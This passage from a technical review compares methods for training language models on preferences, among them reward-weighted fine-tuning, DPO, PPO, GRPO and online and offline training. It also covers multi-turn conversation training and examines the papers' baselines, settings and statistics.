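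More recent versions of reward weighting have done better, though it's less clear that the weights are the reason. Du and colleagues' tables of reward scores for their version, variational alignment with re-weighting (VAR), include DPO and the untrained models but not plain SFT on the same replies. That comparison matters because their formula for the normaliser could cancel most of the reward's effect.

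The normaliser Z for a prompt is the average of exp(r/β) over replies sampled from the reference model. Du and colleagues estimate it from a batch of eight examples, treating the replies to all eight prompts as possible replies to each one. They also multiply each term by the reply's probability under the reference model, which would be reasonable if the replies were a uniform sample of all possible text, as they assume. But a prompt's own reply is far more probable than a reply to another prompt, so its term dominates the sum. This makes the estimate of Z nearly proportional to exp(r/β), so the reward nearly cancels out when exp(r/β) is divided by Z to give the weight.

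With whole-reply probabilities, the cancellation would be almost exact and the weights would be enormous. A usable program presumably works with something like the average probability per token, but much of the problem would remain. Suppose this average is 0.5 for the prompt's own reply and 0.1 for each of the seven others, which all have a reward of −2 because they are off topic. With β = 1, a reply with reward 2 gets a weight of 15.6 and a reply with reward 0 gets 13.5, whereas the correct weights would differ by a factor of 7.4.

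Du and colleagues also tried an estimate based on eight replies sampled separately for each prompt, which avoids the mismatch between prompts and replies. Average accuracy on tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and reasoning was 68.3%, compared with 68.4% with the batch estimate. Such similar scores would be expected if the weights made little difference. The weights could hardly have made much difference in that experiment, because the training data contained only the best of four replies to each prompt.

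A better test of weighting comes from He and colleagues, who compared Direct Advantage Regression (DAR) with SFT on the best of four replies. Both methods sampled new replies during training and used the same AI scores. The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred each trained model's replies to the starting model's.

| Task | Best of four | DAR |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 88.3% | 92.7% |
| Harmlessness | 84.4% | 85.8% |
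| Summaries | 98.1% | 98.3% |

DAR has a clear lead only on helpfulness. The weights may not explain all of that lead, because DAR made four updates on each batch of replies while the best-of-four method made one. Still, DAR's summaries averaged 250 characters and the best-of-four summaries averaged 409, which suggests that length contributed less to DAR's success.

### Reward weighting against DPO

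Du and colleagues trained models with both VAR and DPO on OffsetBias, a set of about 8,500 examples designed to counter common biases such as a preference for long replies. They used a reward model trained on the same dataset to supply VAR's weights and then to grade the replies from both methods on other conversations. The table gives the average grades for some of the models.

| Model | DPO from base | VAR from base | DPO after SFT | VAR after SFT |
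|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 58.4 | 61.5 | 69.0 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.5 | 62.1 | 68.0 | 68.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 63.2 | 67.2 | 58.0 | 68.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, 4-bit | 34.0 | 48.7 | 30.6 | 52.5 |

On Llama-3.1-8B after SFT, VAR's lead of 0.3 is smaller than the reported margin of 0.5 for its score. VAR leads by more when training starts from the base models. But some advantage for VAR on this measure is almost inevitable, because it trained on the same scores that the test measured, while DPO used only which reply in each pair was better.

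DPO's settings may have put it at a further disadvantage. Both methods used learning rates of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, while He and colleagues used 5 × 10⁻⁷ for DPO on a 7-billion-parameter model. The optimisers differed, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but DPO is known to need low learning rates. Its results also suggest that the rate was too high. Validation reward began to decline early in training, and the 32-billion-parameter model finished below its untrained score of 37.3. On Qwen2.5-3B, DPO did worse after SFT than without it.

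A separate test with GPT-4o as the judge avoids the first problem but not the second. When training started from the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, VAR's replies beat the human-preferred ones in the test data 71.1% of the time, and DPO's beat them 49.4% of the time. Length probably doesn't explain VAR's lead in these experiments. AI judges normally favour longer replies, and DPO's were about twice as long as VAR's when the researchers measured replies from the 8-billion-parameter model after SFT.

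With UltraFeedback as the training data, DPO scored 8.7% and VAR 8.3% on AlpacaEval 2.0, which tests everyday requests and corrects for length. On the harder Arena-Hard test, VAR scored 10.8% and DPO 8.6%. Neither result suggests a large difference between the methods.

He et al. compared DAR with stronger versions of DPO. They trained Qwen2-7B with AI feedback from Qwen2-72B-Instruct. The table gives their helpfulness results, again as win rates against the starting model.

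| Method | Feedback | Win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | AI scores | 72.9% | 185 |
| Offline DPO | Human comparisons | 81.3% | 275 |
| RLOO | AI scores | 88.3% | 379 |
| Online DPO | AI comparisons | 89.8% | 654 |
| DAR | AI scores | 92.7% | 362 |

DAR beat online DPO with replies little more than half as long, even though AI judges tend to favour longer ones. However, DAR learned from AI scores, whereas online DPO learned from AI comparisons. The same researchers had found that AI scores agree with people more often than AI comparisons do, so better labels may explain some of DAR's advantage. SLiC, another online method that learns from comparisons, reached 90.9%, only 1.8 points behind DAR.

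The figures are for the best of the 15 to 20 checkpoints that the team saved from each run. Choosing the best checkpoint makes every method look better than it is, especially those with erratic results.

In a second experiment, He and colleagues started from Qwen2-7B-Instruct, already a capable chat model, and used a reward model trained on human preferences. GPT-4 graded the answers on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short conversations. DAR scored 8.53, RLOO 8.50 and the original model 8.40. (DAR's score is 8.526 in the paper's table but 8.572 in its text.) The gap between DAR and RLOO is well within the margins of error, so the choice of algorithm mattered much less here than in the helpfulness test.

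### Reward weighting against reinforcement learning

Online DPO and RLOO were within two points of each other on helpfulness, but PPO did worse than even offline DPO. This is weak evidence about PPO in general. He and colleagues tried 16 combinations of learning rate and penalty for unfinished replies and found PPO very sensitive to these settings. Their critic was a small layer on top of the policy, and they suggest that a separate critic might have worked better. They left PPO out of the MT-Bench experiment because of its poor results.

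RLOO is therefore the more informative comparison. It used the same AI scores as DAR and also sampled four replies per prompt. DAR led by 4.3 points on helpfulness and 1.3 on harmlessness, with replies of similar length. DAR's 18-point lead on summaries is harder to interpret because its summaries were about 50% longer. A longer summary can include more of the original post, and GPT-4 Turbo may have rewarded that.

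Du and colleagues compared VAR with GRPO on two models with 3 billion parameters. On Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO scored 68.2 and VAR 67.3. On Llama-3.2-3B, GRPO needed an SFT stage to train stably and scored 60.3, while VAR scored 61.5 without one. VAR appears to match GRPO on these figures, but both Llama scores are well below those in the separate DPO experiment, where VAR reached 68.5 and DPO 69.0 on the same model after SFT. GRPO was probably trained against the same reward model that graded it. If so, a score more than eight points below both of these suggests that the GRPO run was unsuccessful.

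That comparison contains another error. The scores it lists for the untrained Llama model are the same as those given elsewhere for Qwen2.5-0.5B. This doesn't affect the comparison between VAR and GRPO, but it makes the improvement over the untrained Llama model look slightly larger than it was.

### DPO against PPO

In an often-quoted result from Xu and colleagues, PPO beat DPO in 42% of comparisons, lost in 30% and tied in 28%. They trained Llama-2-7B on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences for helpful and harmless replies. GPT-4, not people, judged the replies. A lead of this size needs about 190 comparisons to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

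The other results on the dataset also favour PPO, by varying amounts. PPO scored 0.718 and DPO 0.611 on a reward model that neither method used in training. When GPT-4 compared each model's replies with the replies people had preferred in the dataset, PPO won 57% of the time and DPO 55%. Against an iterated version of DPO that trained on its own replies, PPO won 36% of direct comparisons, lost 28% and tied 36%. These numbers support a modest advantage for a well-tuned PPO run over DPO in 2024, and a smaller one over iterated DPO.

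The gap was much wider on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. The researchers wanted a model that put safety first, so they preferred the more helpful reply only when both were safe. They first tested several versions of DPO to see how much its data mattered. The helpfulness scores in the table are relative to Beaver, a published model.

| Training | Helpfulness | Safe replies |
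|---|---|---|
| DPO after general SFT | −4.19 | 55.4% |
| DPO after further SFT on safe replies | −1.62 | 71.8% |
| … with pairs of two unsafe replies removed | 2.46 | 80.8% |
| … with pairs of two safe replies removed | −2.86 | 95.8% |
| PPO after general SFT | 1.69 | 99.5% |
| PPO after further SFT on safe replies | 4.47 | 99.6% |

DPO improved substantially when the researchers first trained the model on replies like those in the pairs. The DPO model in their final comparison scored −2.86 for helpfulness, but it was trained without the pairs in which both replies were safe. Removing those pairs also removed most of the information about helpfulness, so the score makes DPO look much less helpful than it could be. Even the most helpful DPO model scored lower on helpfulness than PPO from the same starting model, and it was much less safe. PPO therefore did better here, though by less on helpfulness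 than the final comparison suggests.

Xu and colleagues' most dramatic results came from programming competitions, where the model trained with DPO wrote no correct programs and the one trained with PPO solved 22.4% of one test set. PPO's reward came from running the programs, so these results are poor evidence about conversation.

### How the starting model changes the order

A 2026 experiment shows how much the starting model can matter. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, had GPT-5.1 write 4,000 replies to HH-RLHF prompts, half for adults and half for children. They used these examples in several ways:

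- For SFT, the model imitated the replies.
- For DPO, each GPT-5.1 reply was the chosen one, and an earlier reply from a Qwen model was the rejected one.
- For direct reward training, they ignored the GPT-5.1 replies and used GRPO with a KL penalty. The reward was the average of a helpfulness and a harmlessness score from Gemma-3-27B.
- For their own method, PARED, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish GPT-5.1's replies from the policy's, using eight features such as length, topic and the two Gemma scores. GRPO then rewarded replies that resembled GPT-5.1's.

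Gemini 2.5 Flash compared each trained model's replies with those of the original chat model on 400 prompts for each audience. It compared each pair in both orders, and the researchers excluded pairs where its choice changed. The first row of the table shows each starting model before further training. The original model scores 50% by definition because it would be compared with itself.

| Further training | Qwen2.5-3B, original | Qwen2.5-3B, after SFT | Gemma 3-4B, original | Gemma 3-4B, after SFT |
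|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 79.0% | 50% | 50.1% |
| DPO | 46.9% | 82.0% | 47.1% | 54.2% |
| Direct reward | 72.4% | 73.8% | 68.4% | 75.9% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 85.8% | 51.7% | 61.8% |

Starting from the original Qwen model, direct reward training beat DPO by more than 25 points, but starting from the SFT model, DPO led by 8 points. On Gemma, direct reward training beat DPO from both starting points.

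The first row helps explain this reversal. DPO finished within about four points of its starting model in every column, whereas direct reward training finished between 68% and 76% regardless of where it began. SFT had already raised Qwen to 79%, so DPO, which changed little, was bound to beat direct reward training, which lowered the score towards 74%. DPO's 82.0% therefore comes mainly from the SFT stage, and its margin of error overlaps with that of the SFT model.

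DPO's settings probably explain why it had so little effect. The researchers made one pass through the pairs with β = 0.5. At that β, the loss for a pair is close to zero once the chosen reply's log-probability has risen by 10 relative to the rejected reply's. The GPT-5.1 replies averaged 532 tokens, so making each token about 2% more likely would be enough. A model can probably do this by learning some of GPT-5.1's style, without learning to write equally good replies. The rejected replies came from Qwen, which was a further problem for Gemma because DPO was teaching it to avoid another model's mistakes.

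Direct reward training reduced the share of comparisons won by Qwen's replies to children from 85.8% after SFT to 79.0%. It used the same two scoring prompts for adults and children, while Gemini's instructions depended on the audience. The reward apparently didn't measure some of what the model had learned from the examples.

PARED had the best result on Qwen after SFT, which the researchers take as support for learning a reward from examples instead of just maximising an evaluator's scores. The Gemma results count against this, since direct reward training led by 14 points. DPO also received less training, with 250 updates on batches of 16, compared with 1,250 updates on batches of 64 for the two reinforcement learning methods. Even so, developers can conclude from the table that DPO needs a good SFT model more than reinforcement learning does, at least with a large β and a short run.

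### Online and offline training

Comparisons between DPO and PPO change both the loss and the source of the replies. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) separated the two by using the same loss, IPO, throughout. IPO is a relative of DPO that moves the gap between two replies towards a fixed target instead of widening it without limit. The offline version trained on a fixed set of pairs. For the online version, they trained a preference model on those pairs and used it to label new replies from the current policy.

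They tested both versions on summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat, using T5 models with 770 million parameters. An 11-billion-parameter model replaced human raters, both for labelling the original pairs and for judging the results. At the same KL divergence from the SFT model, online training generally gave better replies, and its best results were higher on all four datasets. The gap was largest for summaries and helpfulness. Tuning doesn't explain the gap, because the researchers tried a range of settings for offline training and only one for online training.

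They then tested several possible explanations:

- **Variety of replies.** They saved all the pairs from an online run, shuffled them and used them for offline training. This brought little improvement except on general chat, where it came close to the online result. In their original order, the same pairs reproduced the online run.
- **Quality of replies.** They built a new offline dataset from the final online policy's replies, which were much better than the originals. The resulting policy was only slightly better than the SFT model.
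- **Accuracy at ranking.** The offline policies ranked 60–70% of the original pairs correctly, while the online ones managed about half. The online policies nevertheless wrote better replies.
- **Model size.** Larger policies didn't close the gap.

The first two results suggest that pairs are most useful when they resemble what the policy would currently write. A pair from late in an online run contrasts two replies that the starting model would rarely produce, so it does little to correct that model's usual mistakes. The data needn't be perfectly fresh, since a small amount of shuffling did no harm. Offline training also improved when the researchers used replies close to those of the starting model. A developer who can afford only one round of labelling is therefore safer labelling the SFT model's own replies than buying pairs of excellent replies from a stronger model.

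The models were small, and the judge was the same model that had supplied the labels, so the gap might be larger or smaller with human raters. But in the experiments on Reddit summaries described earlier, Swamy and colleagues also held the original comparisons and the loss fixed, and they found an online advantage of 10 to 12 points.

Other studies found effects in the same direction but were less well controlled. In He and colleagues' helpfulness test, online DPO beat offline DPO by 8.4 points, but the online version used AI labels while the offline version used human ones, and the online replies were more than twice as long. Fresh samples help only with qualities that the labels measure reliably. Xu and colleagues found that moving from DPO to iterated DPO on HH-RLHF raised the reward model's score from 0.611 to 0.678, but GPT-4 preferred the trained model to the SFT model only 54% of the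 time, up from 53%. On SafeRLHF, 99.9% of replies after iterated DPO were safe, but they were no more helpful.

### Compute and published recipes

Online training takes more computing time because the model has to write replies as it learns. In the table, the measured times from Hu and colleagues are total GPU hours for an 8-billion-parameter model, and those from Du and colleagues are for one pass through the data.

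| Study and model | Method | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, 8B | Filtering | 27.5 GPU hours |
| | RWR | 64 GPU hours |
| | PPO | 730 GPU hours |
| Du and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B | SFT | 28 minutes |
| | DPO | 32 minutes |
| | VAR | 37 minutes |
| | GRPO | 188 minutes |
| Du and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B | VAR | 42 minutes |
| | GRPO | 174 minutes |

RWR took about 9% as much GPU time as PPO in the first study, but that ratio is too favourable to RWR to use for planning today. Hu and colleagues spread PPO's four networks across separate groups of machines, which often had to wait for one another, and they acknowledge they hadn't fully optimised the system.

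VAR took between a fifth and a quarter as long as GRPO. These times apparently leave out the scoring of replies, which Du and colleagues did before training. Their normaliser requires a score for every combination of prompt and reply in each batch of eight, which comes to about 68,000 scores for 8,500 examples. VAR and DPO needed 38 and 39 GB of memory per GPU, more than the 31 GB for SFT because both also load the reference model.

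Labels can cost more than computing time. An offline method saves money on GPUs, but much of that saving disappears if the developer has to pay people to write or compare the replies in its dataset. Among online methods, He and colleagues found that those that learned from scores needed only a third to a fifth as many AI annotations as those that learned from comparisons.

Published recipes don't show which method to choose. Lambert describes some that use DPO, such as Llama 3 Instruct's, and several from 2026 that use reinforcement learning, but when a recipe has several stages, it is seldom clear how much each one contributed.

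## Training over whole conversations

Training on whole conversations raises two problems that don't arise with single replies. Part of the text comes from a user whom training can't change, and a single score at the end has to be used to train all of the model's turns.

### What the user's turns change

Let s_t be the history before the model's turn t, and y_t the model's reply. The user responds to both, which produces the next history, s_{t+1}. After the last reply, the whole conversation gets a reward r. The log-probability of the trajectory is

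Σ log π(y_t | s_t) + Σ log(probability of each user turn).

The second sum doesn't depend on the model's parameters, so its gradient is zero. Training code therefore masks the user's tokens, which stay in the model's context but don't count towards the loss.

The user's terms also cancel in the KL penalty. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani et al., 2024) proves that the KL divergence between two policies over whole conversations is the sum of their average divergences at each of the model's turns. The penalty therefore grows with the number of turns, while the reward is given only once. With β = 0.05 and a log-probability ratio of 12 for every reply, the penalty is 0.6 for one reply and 6 for ten. A β that works for single replies may be much too large for long conversations.

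A common shortcut treats everything before the last reply as a long prompt and trains only on that reply. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, object that another model usually wrote the earlier turns. In use, the model has to continue from its own earlier replies, including any mistakes, which it did not do in training. This mismatch between training and use is called covariate shift.

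The shortcut also does not reward planning. Shani and colleagues give the example of a seller whose very high opening price may seem like a mistake but turn out to be part of a good strategy. They therefore ask for one judgement of the whole conversation instead of one for each turn.

The reward can also depend on the length of the conversation. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest multiplying the quality of the final answer by a factor γ for every turn, to stop the model from asking questions indefinitely. With γ = 0.9, another question is worthwhile only if it raises the expected quality of the answer by more than 11%.

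### Reward-weighted regression: one score for every turn

RWR needs almost no change, because the conversation's score becomes the weight for each of the model's turns. In ReFit, a ten-turn conversation with a score of 0.8 becomes ten training examples, each with a weight of 0.8.

Reward weighting also works on commercial models that offer only ordinary fine-tuning. Mukherjee and colleagues point out that a developer can repeat each example in proportion to its score. If a conversation scores 7.3 out of 10, each of its turns appears seven times with probability 0.7 and eight times with probability 0.3. Repeating examples can't reproduce SWiFt, because SWiFt needs negative weights.

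Giving every turn the same score rewards bad turns in good conversations. These errors average out because helpful turns appear in high-scoring conversations more often than unhelpful ones do, but averaging them out can take a lot of data. If conversation scores have a standard deviation of 2 points and a good opening question raises the average by 0.5 points, a developer would need about 128 conversations with the question and 128 without it for the difference to reach two standard errors.

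Exponential weights favour replies with noisy scores, and an unpredictable user has the same effect as noise. Suppose the model can either answer the houseplant question straight away, for a final score of 0.5, or first ask whether the soil is wet. Half of all users reply to the question, and those conversations score 0.9. The other half lose patience, and theirs score 0.1. Both choices average 0.5, so if the reference model makes each choice half the time, the RLHF optimum does too. Weighted fine-tuning gives different results:

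| Weight | Answer at once | Ask first, on average | Resulting share of asking first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Exponential, β = 0.5 | 2.72 | 3.64 | 57% |
| Exponential, β = 0.1 | 148 | 4,053 | 96% |

With exponential weights, the few conversations that went very well dominate the average, so the model gets credit for having a patient user. Raw weights avoid this. A developer who wants exponential weights can continue the conversation several times from the same turn, average the final scores and apply the exponential to that average.

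### DPO: pairs with a shared history

Each conversation history has its own normaliser Z, which cancels only if the two replies being compared follow the same history. Two complete conversations usually share only their opening message, so Z cancels only for their first replies.

The algebra shows what goes wrong if a developer simply adds up the log-ratios over each conversation. Let V(s) = β log Z(s), and consider a conversation with two model turns. At the RLHF optimum q:

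1. For the second reply, β log[q(y₂)/π_ref(y₂)] = r − V(s₂).
2. For the first reply, β log[q(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)] = (average of V(s₂) over the user's possible responses) − V(s₁).
3. The sum is r − V(s₁) − [V(s₂) − average V(s₂)].

V(s₁) cancels when both conversations start from the same prompt, but the term in square brackets does not. That term measures how favourable the user's actual response was compared with the expected one. DPO on whole conversations ignores this term, so training rewards or penalises the model for chance variation in the user's responses.

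The simplest remedy is to build pairs one turn at a time. StepDPO samples an alternative reply at each turn, and whichever reply leads to the higher-scoring conversation is chosen. Both replies share the same history, so Z cancels.

Recording only which conversation scored higher can still make training favour the reply with the lower average score. Suppose asking about the soil leads to a score of 0.9 for 40% of users and 0.4 for the rest, while answering at once always scores 0.5. Asking averages 0.6 but loses 60% of the comparisons. With β = 0.1 and many such pairs, the DPO optimum makes the odds of asking rather than answering 58 times lower than under the reference model, while the RLHF optimum makes them 2.7 times higher.

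Gao and colleagues avoid this with REFUEL, which fits the size of the difference in scores. Each training example takes five steps:

1. Pick a turn at random.
2. Let the current policy talk with a simulated user up to that turn.
3. Sample two replies to the same history.
4. Continue both conversations to the end and score them.
5. Adjust the policy to reduce [β(log-ratio of the first reply − log-ratio of the second) − (r − r′)]², where r and r′ are the two scores.

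The log-ratios compare the new policy with the one that held the conversations. Squared error is smallest when the prediction equals the average target, so chance differences between users cancel out over many examples. In the example above, the average difference is 0.1, which gives the correct 2.7-fold increase.

REFUEL needs no critic, but it requires generating a lot of text. For conversations with five model turns, one training example requires an average of eight model replies and six simulated user turns, whereas a single-turn pair needs two replies. As in repeated rounds of RWR, each round limits the policy's drift only from the previous round's policy, not from the original model.

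The paper also proves that REFUEL can do nearly as well as any policy that its training conversations cover. They cover a policy if every reply that policy would produce already has a reasonable probability under the current one. This condition is harder to meet in longer conversations. If a better policy is twice as likely as the current one to produce a certain reply at each of ten turns, it is about 1,000 times as likely to produce the whole conversation.

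### RLHF: a user in the loop

RLHF has to generate new conversations as the policy changes, and each conversation needs a user. Real users reply slowly, and an unfinished model may respond badly to them, so developers usually have a second language model play the user.

The simplest approach samples several complete conversations from the same opening and gives every turn in a conversation the same advantage, as GRPO does with the tokens of a single reply. This assigns credit as SWiFt does, but the conversations always come from the current policy.

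Two methods estimate which turns affected the outcome of a conversation. *CollabLLM* (2025) simulates how the conversation might continue after a reply and scores those continuations, so a clarifying question scores well if it leads to a better answer later. The accuracy of this estimate depends on the simulated user and on how many continuations the developer can run.

*SWEET-RL* (2025) trains a critic to grade individual turns using information available in training but hidden from the policy. A critic given information about what the user wants can grade a question better than one given only the conversation. The paper introduces ColBench, a benchmark in which a model and a simulated partner produce a piece of work together, and reports that standard deep RL methods can generalise poorly there. SWEET-RL did significantly better than the methods it was compared with.

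Shani and colleagues drop the reward model's assumption that all conversations can be scored on one scale. People may prefer conversation A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores can express that. Their method, multi-turn preference optimisation (MTPO), looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. They prove that it converges in a simplified setting where the program can store a separate probability for every reply to every conversation history.

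In the first experiment, a T5 model acted as a teacher and a prompted Gemini model as the student. An AI judge compared complete lessons using written principles of effective teaching. MTPO beat a multi-turn form of RLHF, and both beat the single-turn methods. In a second task, the model played a car dealer trying to get a high price. MTPO was trained only on which of two conversations had gone better, yet it did as well as reinforcement learning on the actual prices.

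### ReFit and SWiFt: the main test of reward weighting

Mukherjee and colleagues ran the most detailed comparison of reward weighting and DPO on conversations. The results here are from the NeurIPS 2025 version of their paper, *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization*.

The researchers used six datasets with 500 tasks each, 400 for training and 100 for testing. ARC, MMLU, OpenBookQA and SciQA contain multiple-choice questions. The researchers converted CoSQL's conversations about databases and MathDial's tutoring dialogues into the same format. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct discussed each task with a "teacher" for three turns, and the researchers repeated every conversation three times at different temperatures. GPT-4o, which had the correct answer, scored each conversation from 0 to 10, and this score was the reward.

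All the trained models learned from the same logged conversations:

- **ReFit** weighted each conversation by its reward, and **SWiFt** by its standardised reward.
- **STaR-GATE** ran ordinary SFT on the highest-scoring conversations. A second version added distillation, in which a student model learns from the trained one.
- **StepDPO** trained on a better and a worse reply at each turn.
- **DPO** used the final replies as direct answers to the original question, to show what is possible without a conversation.

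The table gives the percentage of correct final answers. The first figure in each cell is for "thinking mode", in which the model was instructed to put its reasoning between special tags, and the second is for conversations without tags.

| Method | ARC | MMLU | OpenBookQA | SciQA | CoSQL | MathDial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWiFt | 79.9 / 77.8 | 70.3 / 72.2 | 68.1 / 76.6 | 92.5 / 95.0 | 65.0 / 65.8 | 19.3 / 9.7 |
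| ReFit | 78.9 / 77.3 | 71.0 / 69.2 | 65.0 / 75.6 | 91.6 / 94.5 | 65.0 / 62.5 | 8.7 / 6.0 |
| STaR-GATE | 69.9 / 79.7 | 60.0 / 68.4 | 65.5 / 75.1 | 81.9 / 90.0 | 61.7 / 60.8 | 4.7 / 10.7 |
| STaR-GATE, distilled | 75.8 / 71.0 | 55.5 / 59.4 | 69.0 / 71.1 | 90.3 / 90.0 | 49.2 / 20.8 | 11.7 / 20.0 |
| StepDPO | 64.0 / 62.8 | 63.9 / 52.6 | 61.1 / 51.7 | 81.9 / 74.6 | 52.5 / 29.2 | 14.7 / 20.7 |
| DPO | 64.7 / 63.8 | 63.9 / 54.9 | 61.9 / 50.2 | 79.2 / 76.1 | 51.7 / 28.3 | 14.7 / 21.0 |
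| Untrained model | 37.7 / 56.5 | 27.7 / 30.1 | 36.3 / 43.3 | 49.6 / 65.2 | 20.0 / 12.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

Mukherjee and colleagues see these results as confirming their objection to reducing a graded reward to a yes or a no. The best test of that objection is to compare SWiFt with STaR-GATE, since both fine-tune on complete conversations and differ mainly in how they use the scores. SWiFt leads by an average of 8.6 points with tags, but without them it leads by only 2.1 and trails STaR-GATE on two of the six datasets. If discarding the finer grades were the main problem, it should have hurt STaR-GATE in both modes.

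The margins of error are also wider than they look. The standard errors for ARC correspond to about 289 independent conversations, but the test set had 100 tasks, each repeated three times. SWiFt's 10-point lead over STaR-GATE in thinking mode is 2.8 standard errors if all the conversations are independent, and 1.6 if the three attempts at each task always give the same result.

### What the models seem to have learned

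The untrained model's results suggest that much of the improvement was in the format of the answers. The model had to write "The answer is" followed by a letter. Before training, it scored 27.7% on MMLU in thinking mode, close to the roughly 25% expected from guessing among four options, and zero on MathDial. A score of zero over hundreds of conversations is hard to explain by lack of knowledge, so the scoring program probably failed to find an answer in the required format, at least in many cases. The published examples show long replies that break off mid-sentence.

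GPT-4o's scores support this explanation. The table gives its overall scores in thinking mode.

| Method | ARC | MMLU | OpenBookQA | SciQA | CoSQL | MathDial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWiFt | 7.19 | 5.59 | 6.16 | 7.61 | 4.87 | 1.88 |
| ReFit | 7.12 | 5.59 | 5.84 | 7.64 | 4.91 | 2.38 |
| STaR-GATE | 6.67 | 5.34 | 6.01 | 7.08 | 5.28 | 2.46 |
| DPO | 5.72 | 4.77 | 5.09 | 5.96 | 4.34 | 1.61 |
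| Untrained model | 6.47 | 5.87 | 5.99 | 7.00 | 5.65 | 2.01 |

SWiFt trained on these scores, but its average over the six datasets rose only from 5.50 to 5.55, and its scores on MMLU, CoSQL and MathDial fell. Its average accuracy over the same conversations, however, rose from about 29% to 66%. GPT-4o also separately graded whether the model was moving towards the correct answer, and on MMLU the untrained model scored slightly higher, at 6.57 against 6.42. Without tags, SWiFt improved the average overall score more, from 5.64 to 6.02.

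The MathDial results are a poor basis for ranking the methods. Every method did worse than guessing in both modes, and in thinking mode STaR-GATE had the highest GPT-4o score but answered only 4.7% of the questions correctly.

DPO's poor results have several possible causes. On ARC, the DPO model used the thinking tags in only 8.7% of conversations, compared with 97.9% for SWiFt and 75.1% for the untrained model. Missing tags can't explain the whole gap, because DPO was just as far behind when no tags were required. But the sharp fall suggests that training damaged the model's ability to follow instructions. For plain DPO, this may be because it learned to answer directly and was then tested in conversation. StepDPO trained on conversational turns but used the tags only 8.0% of the time, so likelihood displacement or unsuitable settings may also have contributed. The paper's tables of training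 settings cover weighted fine-tuning and distillation but give no β or learning rate for DPO.

Mukherjee and colleagues also had Claude 4 Opus score the ARC conversations. It gave SWiFt 6.28 and DPO 4.29, so the gap between these two doesn't depend on GPT-4o being the judge. The scores for STaR-GATE and the untrained model are less trustworthy, because all twelve either match GPT-4o's or are lower by exactly 0.5 or 1, with identical margins of error. This is very unlikely if Claude graded them independently.

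The bigger limitation is that the teacher followed a script. It asked the question, then why some options might be wrong, then for a final answer. It said "That's a good start" even if the first reply was wrong. Nothing the model wrote could change what the teacher said next, so the model had no reason to plan for the teacher's replies, and the experiment hardly tests whether giving every turn equal credit is good enough.

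In a second experiment, the model asked one question about one of the options, and another copy of Llama answered it. On OpenBookQA, ReFit got 28% right, SWiFt 24%, StepDPO 20% and the other methods 10%. On SciQA, ReFit got 24%, SWiFt 26% and the rest 6–14%. Each figure is based on about 50 conversations, and the best are no better than guessing. The untrained model got the highest GPT-4o score on both datasets. Multiple-choice questions are also a strange test of clarification, since the user has no private information to reveal.

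As conversations grew from four turns to ten, accuracy on OpenBookQA fell from 93% to 60% for SWiFt and from 93% to 87% for ReFit. There were only 15 conversations at each length, so at ten turns SWiFt had 9 correct answers and ReFit had 13. It is still worth checking whether negative weights do more harm over many turns, particularly because the listed settings specify four passes through the data, although the paper describes a single pass.

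The results show that reward-weighted fine-tuning can improve a model's behaviour in a fixed kind of conversation with little compute. They don't show how it compares with reinforcement learning, because there was no PPO or GRPO baseline. *DRIFT* (ICML 2026) provides some of the missing comparison. It samples conversations from a fixed reference policy, weights them by their final rewards and runs weighted SFT. It matched or exceeded multi-turn reinforcement learning while using about as much compute as ordinary SFT. DRIFT is designed for tasks where a user or program gives brief feedback and the model tries again, which are easier to score than open conversation.

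### Results from multi-turn reinforcement learning

Gao and colleagues used REFUEL to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with Llama-3.1-70B playing a user who could respond to what the model said and GPT-4 judging the conversations. REFUEL beat DPO and REBEL, a single-turn method with the same kind of regression loss. Its advantage was greatest in later turns, as one would expect if covariate shift were the problem. In long conversations, the trained model also did better than Llama-3.1-70B. However, Llama-3.1-70B played the user in both training and testing, so some of the gain may come from learning how that particular model behaves.

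Later work has moved to customer service and tutoring. *Decoupling Strategy and Execution in Task-Focused Dialogue via Goal-Oriented Preference Optimization* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) introduces GOPO, a method that divides the job between two models. One chooses a sequence of up to five skills for the turn, and the other writes a reply that uses them. The main measure is whether the model completed three parts of the customer's task, with more credit for using fewer turns.

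| Training of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model | Mgshop | MultiWOZ | Tmall store A | Tmall store B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.745 | 0.613 | 0.679 | 0.669 |
| SFT | 0.836 | 0.702 | 0.769 | 0.759 |
| PPO | 0.858 | 0.750 | 0.804 | 0.813 |
| GOPO | 0.924 | 0.754 | 0.839 | 0.842 |

PPO improved on SFT in all four datasets, by 2 to 5 points, and GOPO added between 0.5 and 7. GOPO's rewards are more local than the whole-conversation business results that Xu, Ren and colleagues say it optimises. The planner is rewarded for matching a skill sequence that a teacher model wrote in advance, and GPT-4 scores the individual replies. These frequent rewards make it easy to tell which turn deserves credit, but they also train the planner to copy the teacher's strategy, even if another would have served the customer better.

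The tutoring system EDUARDO uses a single reward at the end of each conversation. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, used a variant of GRPO to train tutors in conversations of up to 22 turns with a frozen Llama-3.1-8B model as the student. Before the lesson, the researchers measured how often the student could solve a problem. The tutor then taught it a similar problem, and the student retried the first one with only its own notes from the lesson. The reward was the share of the possible improvement that the student achieved, minus a deduction if the tutor was long-winded. For example, if the student's success rate rose from 40% to 70%, the reward before the deduction was 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. A tutor that made a factual error or gave away the solution got a fixed penalty instead.

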